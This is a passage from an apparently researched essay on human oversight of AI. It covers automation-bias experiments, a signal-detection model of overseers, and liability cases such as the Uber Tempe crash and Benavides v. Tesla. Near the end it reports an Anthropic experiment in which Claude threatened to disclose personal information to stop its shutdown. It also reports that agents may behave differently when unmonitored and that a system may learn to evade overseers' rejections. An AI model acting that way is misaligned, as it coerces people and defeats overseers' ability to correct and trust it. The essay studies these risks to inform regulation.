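The difference between average performance and error-catching may also account for two findings about explanations that seem to conflict. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from an AI that explained its output than from one that did not. These findings can both be true if the AI is usually right, because trusting it more then raises a person's average score even though she catches fewer of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory and don't establish causes. The same applies to their finding that people and AI did better together when they divided the subtasks, although that result fits Chiodo and colleagues' preference for involving people earlier.

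An experiment from the European Commission's research service tested oversight more directly. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked without AI, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

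Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because participants overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In a summary for policymakers, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

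These overseers were far better placed to correct the system than the benefits officer is. They could reject any recommendation, and the screen showed them that the AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman. But many of them seem to have lacked fitting intentions. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant did, or how much money the applicant repaid, so rejecting a biased recommendation could cost them money. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in an HR manager who must both find the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. Better explanations wouldn't resolve this conflict, but clearer instructions on when to override the AI might, and participants asked for them.

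Reliance can also grow with time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises social psychologist Nicolas Spatola's own experiments on how the form of assistance affects people. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this holds outside the laboratory, an agency that tests its officers in their first week will overestimate how many errors they catch in their second year.

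Overseers sometimes succeed. Green himself mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect in a Pennsylvania county, that found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It probably helped that the score was only one input to their decision about whether to investigate. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and almost half of their remaining mistakes came from automation bias. By studying these failures, the researchers learned about the AI's errors and adjusted the model, which is a system correction in the terms used here.

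Design can help too. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for certain tasks people choose more accurately this way than without the restriction. This directs the person's attention to cases where the system's confidence is low. It does little to catch high-confidence errors, such as the algorithm's treatment of back pay.

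### Catching errors without overriding everything

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory was developed for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. It distinguishes between how well an overseer can tell errors from normal behavior and how readily they report an error, which a count of caught errors combines.

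Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Suppose outputs vary in how suspicious they look to her, and wrong outputs look more suspicious on average. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all.

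The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious an output must look before she overrides it. At *c* = 0, the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. A positive *c* means she demands more evidence and overrides less often. She overrides a fraction Φ(d′/2 − *c*) of the wrong outputs and Φ(−d′/2 − *c*) of the correct ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose the benefits algorithm produces 10,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and an officer reviews them with a sensitivity of 1.5. If her criterion is +1, she overrides Φ(−0.25), or 40 percent, of the wrong flags and Φ(−1.75), or 4 percent, of the correct ones. That saves 40 families from losing their income by mistake but lets 397 fraudulent claims continue. The table compares this officer with a more suspicious one and a better-informed one.

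| Sensitivity and criterion | Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags missed | Correct flags overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, *c* = +1 | 40 | 60 | 397 |
| d′ = 1.5, *c* = 0 | 77 | 23 | 2,244 |
| d′ = 2.5, *c* = +0.5 | 77 | 23 | 397 |

Lowering the criterion from +1 to 0 catches 37 more wrong flags but overrides 1,847 more correct ones, or about 50 for each additional wrongly flagged family. Raising sensitivity to 2.5 catches the same 37 without overriding any more correct flags.

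Whether the lower criterion is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a wrong flag is *k* times as bad as overriding a correct one, the best criterion in this example satisfies d′ × *c* = ln(99/*k*), where 99 is the ratio of correct to wrong flags. With d′ at 1.5, the best criterion is +1 if *k* is about 22 and 0 if *k* is 99. How many fraudulent payments a society should tolerate to protect one honest family is a political question. If an agency gives its officers no guidance, each of them has to answer it alone.

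The example also shows why the same overseer can look useless with one system and valuable with another. If all mistakes count equally, the algorithm alone makes 100 wrong decisions. Adding the officer with a criterion of +1 raises the total to 457, because she misses 60 wrong flags and overrides 397 correct ones. If 3,000 of the 10,000 flags were wrong, the same officer, with the same sensitivity and criterion, would catch 1,204 of them and override only 280 correct flags, reducing wrong decisions from 3,000 to 2,076. By this count, an overseer helps most when the system is so poor that it should be repaired first. Differences in how often the machine was wrong may explain part of the disagreement between studies of oversight.

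The resemblance between some wrong flags and correct ones also complicates the match between effectiveness and fair blame. An officer who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions to a reasonable degree will still miss some wrong flags because of it. At a sensitivity of 1.5, she could catch nearly all 100 wrong flags only by also overriding most of the correct ones. A single miss therefore doesn't show that she was careless. To judge that, her supervisor would need to know whether the flag looked unusually suspicious, or whether she misses more wrong flags than colleagues with the same information.

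The threat of blame can make an officer more or less willing to override the system, depending on which mistake gets punished. If the agency disciplines officers who let fraud through, they will override less. After a scandal over wrongly stopped payments, they may override far more. Sterz and colleagues give an example in which overseers must file a report after each override, and let doubtful outputs through because they can't explain their suspicion. The medical experiments on blame suggest a similar pressure, since mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed what the AI had found.

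A threat can't give the officer information that isn't on her screen. Raising her sensitivity takes better evidence, more time, a clearer display, or training with examples of the system's mistakes. But if she already has useful evidence and isn't looking at it, a reason to look could also make her more sensitive in practice. Experiments can test whether accountability provides that reason.

### Does being held responsible make people more accurate?

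Much of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These are errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions even though the instruments contradicted them. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without the aid (about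 89, compared with 84), because it was usually right.

Skitka writes that such errors occurred even after training taught participants that they were primarily responsible for all decisions. In three follow-up studies, participants read scenarios that set the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side, and they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably stopped checking the gauges, rather than reading them and dismissing what they showed.

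If overseers fail to check a system's output, making them accountable could help. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what participants were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. What employers hold people accountable for therefore matters, since an officer accountable for her speed has no similar reason to check the evidence.

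Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in a modern cockpit and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they had internalised a sense of accountability tended to do better, but that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have made little difference because pilots already answer for every flight, so a further demand from a researcher adds little. Benefits officers and radiologists may be more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

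Later tests also had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. The sample was small, and students could also look at the images and judge for themselves.

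In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI dashboard for choosing between job applicants. They tested three steps an employer might take under an oversight rule: warning users about system errors, reminding them of their responsibility for the decision, and showing them less condensed data. BrainFacts, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that more detailed data on each candidate helped but stressing responsibility did not.

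A reminder is weaker than having to justify a decision afterwards, which may explain why it failed where some of the cockpit experiments succeeded. None of these studies tested the threat of a lawsuit or dismissal, so they can't show whether such penalties make overseers more careful or merely more defensive. In the experiments where accountability worked, people also had reliable gauges or images to check. The benefits officer has no equivalent, and holding her accountable for every wrong flag would not give her one. Putting the payroll records on her screen would. It would be worth testing whether accountability makes her read them only once they are there.

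## Who is liable when oversight fails

Nobody in those experiments risked a lawsuit, but real overseers may be sued. If the responsibility reading is accurate about the law, fines, claims and prosecutions after an oversight failure should usually fall on the overseer. In the EU, most fines and claims fall on her employer or the company that built the system. Criminal charges, professional sanctions and workplace discipline stay with the overseer because her employer can't take them over.

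### Fines and compensation under the AI Act and the GDPR

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers can be fined for neglecting their oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient rule for small firms. It also requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that, as the Act defines it, doesn't include an employee who monitors the system.

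Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives that employee a legal duty of her own, and even the two-person rule for biometric matches binds only the deployer. But a deployer can be an individual, such as a self-employed radiologist who buys a diagnostic system for her practice. She is both its deployer and its overseer, so she would have the deployer's duties and face the fines herself.

The welfare agency in the benefits case might escape a fine, since each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies. There may be more than one company to pursue on the provider's side. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a firm builds an AI agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The two companies have different obligations, and the deployer has its own.

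Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It must follow the rules and be able to show that it does. The agency is the controller, and the benefits officer acts under its authority. If the agency broke the rule on automated decisions, the family could claim compensation from it, and the agency would have to pay unless it proved that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2024 judgment involving the German legal information company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability just by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. So, at least in data protection claims, the agency couldn't avoid liability just by blaming the officer, as the responsibility reading predicts it would try to do.

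### Defective products and a withdrawn directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability promises for AI oversight, notes that member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also helps claimants with evidence. For example, courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

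Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and this includes mistakes by an overseer. If a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and a careless doctor doesn't notice, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. It may separately try to recover some of the money from the doctor or her hospital under national law. But if the overseer is the person injured, such as a factory worker who failed to stop the robot that hit her, her own fault can reduce her compensation, possibly to nothing.

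A manufacturer that sells a system only for use under expert supervision could still argue that the system was not defective, because under that supervision it was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Article 14 of the AI Act may weaken this defence. The directive presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of damage that occurred. If courts count Article 14 among those requirements, the maker of a high-risk system that nobody could effectively oversee would have to rebut the presumption that it was defective.

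None of this would help the family in the benefits case, because the directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not loss of income on its own.

The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault. If a provider or deployer had neglected certain duties, courts could have presumed that the neglect caused the AI system's harmful output. One of the listed failures was designing a high-risk system that people could not effectively oversee, which would have given claimants a direct link between Article 14 and compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that there is no successor.

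Even if the EU had adopted the proposal, it probably would not have covered the benefits case. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account, on the grounds that the victim could trace such harm to a person. In the benefits case, that person would have been the officer, because she clicked. This exclusion is some of the best evidence for the responsibility reading in EU drafting, although the proposal never became law and the exclusion covered only the directive's special rules on evidence. Ordinary claims against the agency would have remained available.

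### Why victims usually sue the employer

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. In England, the employee remains liable too, but a claimant gains little by suing an employee with modest savings when the employer is insured. In Germany, the state takes over a public official's liability to the injured person and can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A German benefits officer who approved one wrong flag out of 120 would therefore almost certainly pay the family nothing.

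This protects the officer's money better than her reputation. To win on vicarious liability, the family would have to show that she was negligent, so the case would be about her conduct even though the agency would pay. The family could avoid this by claiming that the agency itself was negligent in allowing only four minutes per flag, but the agency holds the evidence about workloads and software that they would need.

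The officer's employer can also discipline her, as the Detroit police department did with two officers after its false facial recognition match. Disciplinary decisions like these often stay inside the organisation, so court records will understate how much blame overseers take. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, social workers who use predictive algorithms face blame for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Licensed professionals may also have to answer to a regulator that can stop them from working. In the worst cases, a prosecutor can charge the overseer with a crime.

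Providers and deployers can use contracts to decide which of them bears the cost of failed human oversight. A provider might promise to pay for failures, which would give it a reason to keep the oversight real, but Bauer's model suggests such promises may not work. If a client loses €100,000 and can prove the failure only half the time, the provider must promise €200,000 for the client to break even on average. The provider also needs enough capital to make that promise believable, and courts that limit agreed damages to the actual loss won't enforce it in full. English courts allow a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional expertise as such an interest. The model's figures are calibrations rather than estimates from data.

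### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state's only rule on operating such cars was a minimal human oversight requirement that someone, inside or outside the car, should direct its movement if necessary.

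The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't equipped it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

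The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so would lessen the impact but not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator in those situations. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could review footage of its operators to check that they were paying attention, but rarely did.

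The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It found that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or at least reduce its force, if she had been attentive. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The agency does not assign fault, and federal law bars lawyers from using its reports in suits for damages.

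Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

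Elish opened her 2019 article with this crash, before it was clear whether the operator would face charges. The crash only partly fits her concept. The operator had real control, since she could have put the phone away and probably saved Herzberg's life, and she was much better placed to prevent harm than the benefits officer. But Uber controlled the software, the brakes, the staffing and the monitoring, and had good reason to expect that someone alone in a car that mostly drove itself would stop paying attention. If Uber and the operator shared control and Uber had more of it, the criminal law placed far too much of the blame on the operator.

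Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while the operator was prosecuted, so civil and criminal liability fell on different parties. Htin mentions the settlement, but he overstates the case when he calls the operator a liability sponge who absolved the failures of the automated design. Uber also corrected much of what had gone wrong. After the crash it kept Volvo's emergency braking available, put a second operator back in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. The NTSB had recorded these changes before the operator was charged, so her prosecution can't have prompted them.

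### Benavides v. Tesla

A year after the Tempe crash, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Autopilot requires constant supervision, so McGee was its overseer, but he had no employer who could be held liable for his mistakes.

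The driver contributed a great deal to the crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, he was using Autopilot on a kind of road that the instructions warned against, and he was pressing the accelerator in a 45-mile-per-hour zone. Over three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring the car's attention warnings, including one on that drive. A strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he shifted into park and back into drive.

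Before the trial, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where it wasn't designed to work, and because it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The argument about attention matters beyond cars because it would make a manufacturer liable for failing to keep its overseers effective. The judge also mentioned a staged Tesla video from 2016, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This is an unusually candid statement of the responsibility reading, though it comes from advertising rather than legal analysis.

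In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's third of a larger total, because Florida law generally makes defendants pay in proportion to their fault. Under the EU directive's rule on third parties, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from the manufacturer.

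A third is a plausible estimate of Tesla's control over the crash. McGee steered, accelerated and looked away, while Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how easily a driver could turn it back on after ignoring its warnings. In money terms, the result is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had put all of the blame on McGee. Tesla now owes more than five times its share of the compensation, while McGee settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Mock jurors in the car experiments rarely learned anything about the manufacturer's decisions, whereas much of this case concerned what Tesla had designed and advertised.

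The verdict may be overturned. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the driver is to blame. They say that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of the driver's recklessness, and that the missing features the plaintiffs pointed to, such as cameras to monitor the driver, were not standard at the time. They also warn that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car brake for things that aren't there and cause other crashes.

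These are reasonable objections to requiring new technology, but they don't fully answer the complaint about strikeouts. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer wait before McGee could use Autopilot again would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and McGee might have driven just as badly without Autopilot. But the change would have needed no new hardware, since the car already counted his strikeouts.

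The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed the company and want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages if the appeals court doesn't throw the case out, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict in November, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

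Other juries may decide such cases differently. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury found Tesla not liable. Since the *Benavides* verdict, however, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers gave a federal court a brief that cited judicial decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge couldn't find the decisions, the two at first stood by them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules already required lawyers to make sure their filings were accurate.

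It was fair that the lawyers, as overseers, took nearly all the blame for submitting ChatGPT's false citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a decision exists, and the lawyers had the training, the authority and a professional duty to do so. ChatGPT's developer had some causal responsibility for the false citations, but the lawyers had nearly all the control over whether they reached the court.

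The threat of sanctions has not stopped other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations and publicly reprimanded them. She reasoned from the number of similar cases that fines and embarrassment were not deterring people. Sanctions may still prevent some errors, since there is no count of the lawyers who check their citations because they fear a fine. But the repeated cases suggest that holding overseers responsible leaves many errors uncorrected, even when checking takes little effort and the overseer is clearly to blame.

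### Can a duty be impossible to fulfil?

Htin argues more generally against oversight duties. People's attention fades when they passively monitor a system that usually works, so they are least alert when it fails. A regulator who requires them to intervene at that moment is asking for something humans cannot reliably do. Merely operating the system then becomes what he calls a constructive breach of duty, and the overseer becomes liable for the system's defects.

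Negligence law requires only reasonable care. American courts sometimes express this standard with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

In the earlier example, 100 of the benefits algorithm's 10,000 flags were wrong. If a wrongly stopped payment costs a family €5,000, the expected loss is €50 per flag. If showing officers the payroll records and giving them time to read them would cost €6 per flag and catch half of the wrong flags, it would prevent €25 of expected harm per flag. On these invented figures, the agency is negligent because it refuses to spend the €6. The officer is not at fault, because she can't open the records and so can't take this precaution herself.

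Htin imagines a hospital whose AI system finds tumours from patterns invisible to the human eye. The burden of checking its output by looking at the scan is effectively infinite, so a doctor who fails to do so is arguably not negligent. But Htin fears that courts will infer from the harm itself that someone must have skipped a precaution. He thinks this is especially likely with AI because even the developers often can't explain why a system failed.

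The appeal to reasonable care is also less convincing for tasks that are easy to do once but impossible to get right every time. Any driver can check her mirrors before changing lanes, but nobody does it without fail for forty years. A court looks only at the occasion when she forgot, and may well find her negligent even though an occasional lapse was inevitable. Monitoring a reliable machine is a similar task, and having so little to do makes lapses more likely. An overseer could therefore be as attentive as humanly possible over a year and still be negligent when the system fails. Htin's argument is strongest in such cases and much weaker for the operator in Tempe, who was watching a show rather than struggling to concentrate.

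The argument also doesn't show that the AI Act makes overseers liable. If no human can do what Article 14 requires for a particular system, the organisations that designed and deployed it are in breach. They can redesign the system, add a second person or stop using it, and the overseer usually can't do any of these.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Doctors are a harder case because their profession already holds them responsible for the final decision. In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warned that a clinician who accepts an AI system's recommendation may be held liable for the system's mistakes. A patient's lawyer knows how to bring a malpractice claim against a doctor, but to sue the software company would have to prove what was wrong with the software.

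Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American product law, a company that makes prescription drugs or certain medical devices can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. If courts extended this to diagnostic AI, a company could disclose its system's error rate to the hospital and leave the doctor to decide which outputs to distrust. The doctor might know that 3 percent of the negative results were wrong but not which ones. The radiology experiments suggest that she would also risk a harsher verdict if she overrode the system when it was right.

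How much a doctor personally pays for missing a system's error depends on where she works. In the English National Health Service, a state-backed scheme covers negligence claims against hospitals, so a hospital doctor very rarely pays compensation herself, though she can still face a disciplinary hearing or an investigation by the medical regulator. An American doctor in private practice typically needs her own malpractice insurance, and a claim can raise her premiums and stay on her record when she changes jobs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help patients sue the system's manufacturer, but a doctor who should have caught the error can still be liable too.

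The law therefore exposes organisations to far more liability than the responsibility reading implies. Deployers and providers face regulators' fines and most claims for compensation, while overseers who are employees seldom pay. Moral crumple zones are most likely where the overseer is self-employed, where a licensing body or an employer judges her conduct without examining the system's design, or where a prosecutor finds it easier to prove one person's lapse than a company's bad decisions, as with the operator in Tempe. The benefits officer is probably more likely to be disciplined by her manager, who decided how many flags she had to review each day, than sued by the family.

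## What each reading implies for systems with misaligned goals

Neither disciplining the benefits officer nor compensating the family would change the algorithm. When the algorithm misreads back wages, a programmer could probably fix the mistake once somebody found it. A misaligned goal is harder to spot. If the algorithm had learned to maximise money recovered by flagging claimants who rarely appeal, it would do well on the measure its developers chose, and the people it harmed would be the least likely to complain.

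If human oversight is meant to correct system behavior, it addresses a misaligned goal only if what overseers notice leads someone to change that goal. If it is meant to assign responsibility, someone who can change the goal has to be blamed or made to pay.

### An override leaves the goal in place

Rejecting a flag spares one family, but the algorithm scores the next claimant the same way until someone retrains it on a better objective, restricts what it may flag, or withdraws it.

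A single override also reveals little about the goal. If one flag in 200 is wrong because of the bad objective, an officer who reviews 120 flags a day sees about three of these a week. If she catches 40 percent of them, she rejects about one a week. She has no particular reason to think this week's case has anything in common with last week's. Someone would have to pool rejections from the whole agency to notice that the families in these cases rarely appeal.

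Overrides could make the problem worse. A rejected flag recovers no money, so if the provider keeps retraining the algorithm on money recovered, the algorithm may learn to avoid the flags that officers reject. Officers judge by what is on their screens, so the wrongful flags that remained would be the most convincing ones. Nannini and colleagues list a similar compliance problem for AI agents: reinforcement learning (training through rewards) may lead a system to evade oversight.

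*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its AI model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut Claude down. Claude reasoned that it couldn't advance its goal offline, and threatened to disclose someone's personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. An overseer who intercepted the message would have prevented the blackmail, but Claude would have kept pursuing its goal with the same disregard for limits.

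Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't. If that happens in real deployments, a record with no overrides is weak evidence that a system's goal is sound.

An agent can also have the right goal and pursue it badly. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude ran an office vending machine and was supposed to make a profit, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. Fixing this requires a more capable system rather than a different objective, and a provider couldn't tell from a count of overrides which of the two it needed. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, and the results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away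 a games console. So a provider that repairs a system still needs to check that the repair works where its customers use it.

### From an override to a repair under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act lets an overseer reject an output or stop the system. Other provisions impose the duty to repair it, and they are some of the best evidence for the correction reading, since a legislature that only wanted someone to blame would hardly have needed them. But they work only if what the overseer learns reaches someone who can change the system's goal, and that information can get lost at any step.

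**The deployer notices a problem.** Article 26(5), in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and inform the provider "where relevant". If the agency has reason to think using the algorithm as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules. Suspending use would protect this agency's claimants, but not those of other agencies with the same software.

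Article 26 doesn't require the agency to count overrides or ask officers for their reasons. Because monitoring follows the provider's instructions, a provider that doesn't ask about overrides may never hear of them. The agency must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so older logs may be gone by the time an audit uncovers a pattern. The agency also has a motive not to look closely, since it must suspend its use of the algorithm if it finds a serious risk.

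Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the Act doesn't require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This reading seems too narrow, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and Article 26(3) assumes they will implement the measures the provider indicates. Still, even an agency that did all of this could satisfy the Act without telling the provider how often its officers reject a flag.

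The European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out the provider's duty to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. The provider is best placed to notice a bad objective because it can look for patterns in data from every agency that uses the algorithm. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn after they go on sale.

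But Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, and the provider decides what to look for. The original wording, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page, required the Commission to adopt detailed rules and a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of systems like the benefits algorithm three months before their main duties begin.

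Article 73 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 73*) requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

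An overseer's successes don't appear in these reports, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm or an infringement of rights. The definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the officer rejects a wrongful flag, there is usually nothing to report. Even if she approves it and the family loses income, that loss may count only if the agency or the provider breached an obligation protecting fundamental rights.

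The provider might also argue that the officer's approval, rather than its algorithm, caused the loss. The definition makes this argument harder because it includes harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Even so, a provider inclined to blame the overseer has less reason to examine its algorithm's objective, so blame could hinder correction in this case.

**The provider repairs the system.** The central rule, on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, is that a provider with reason to think its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. As soon as the provider becomes aware that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the risk.

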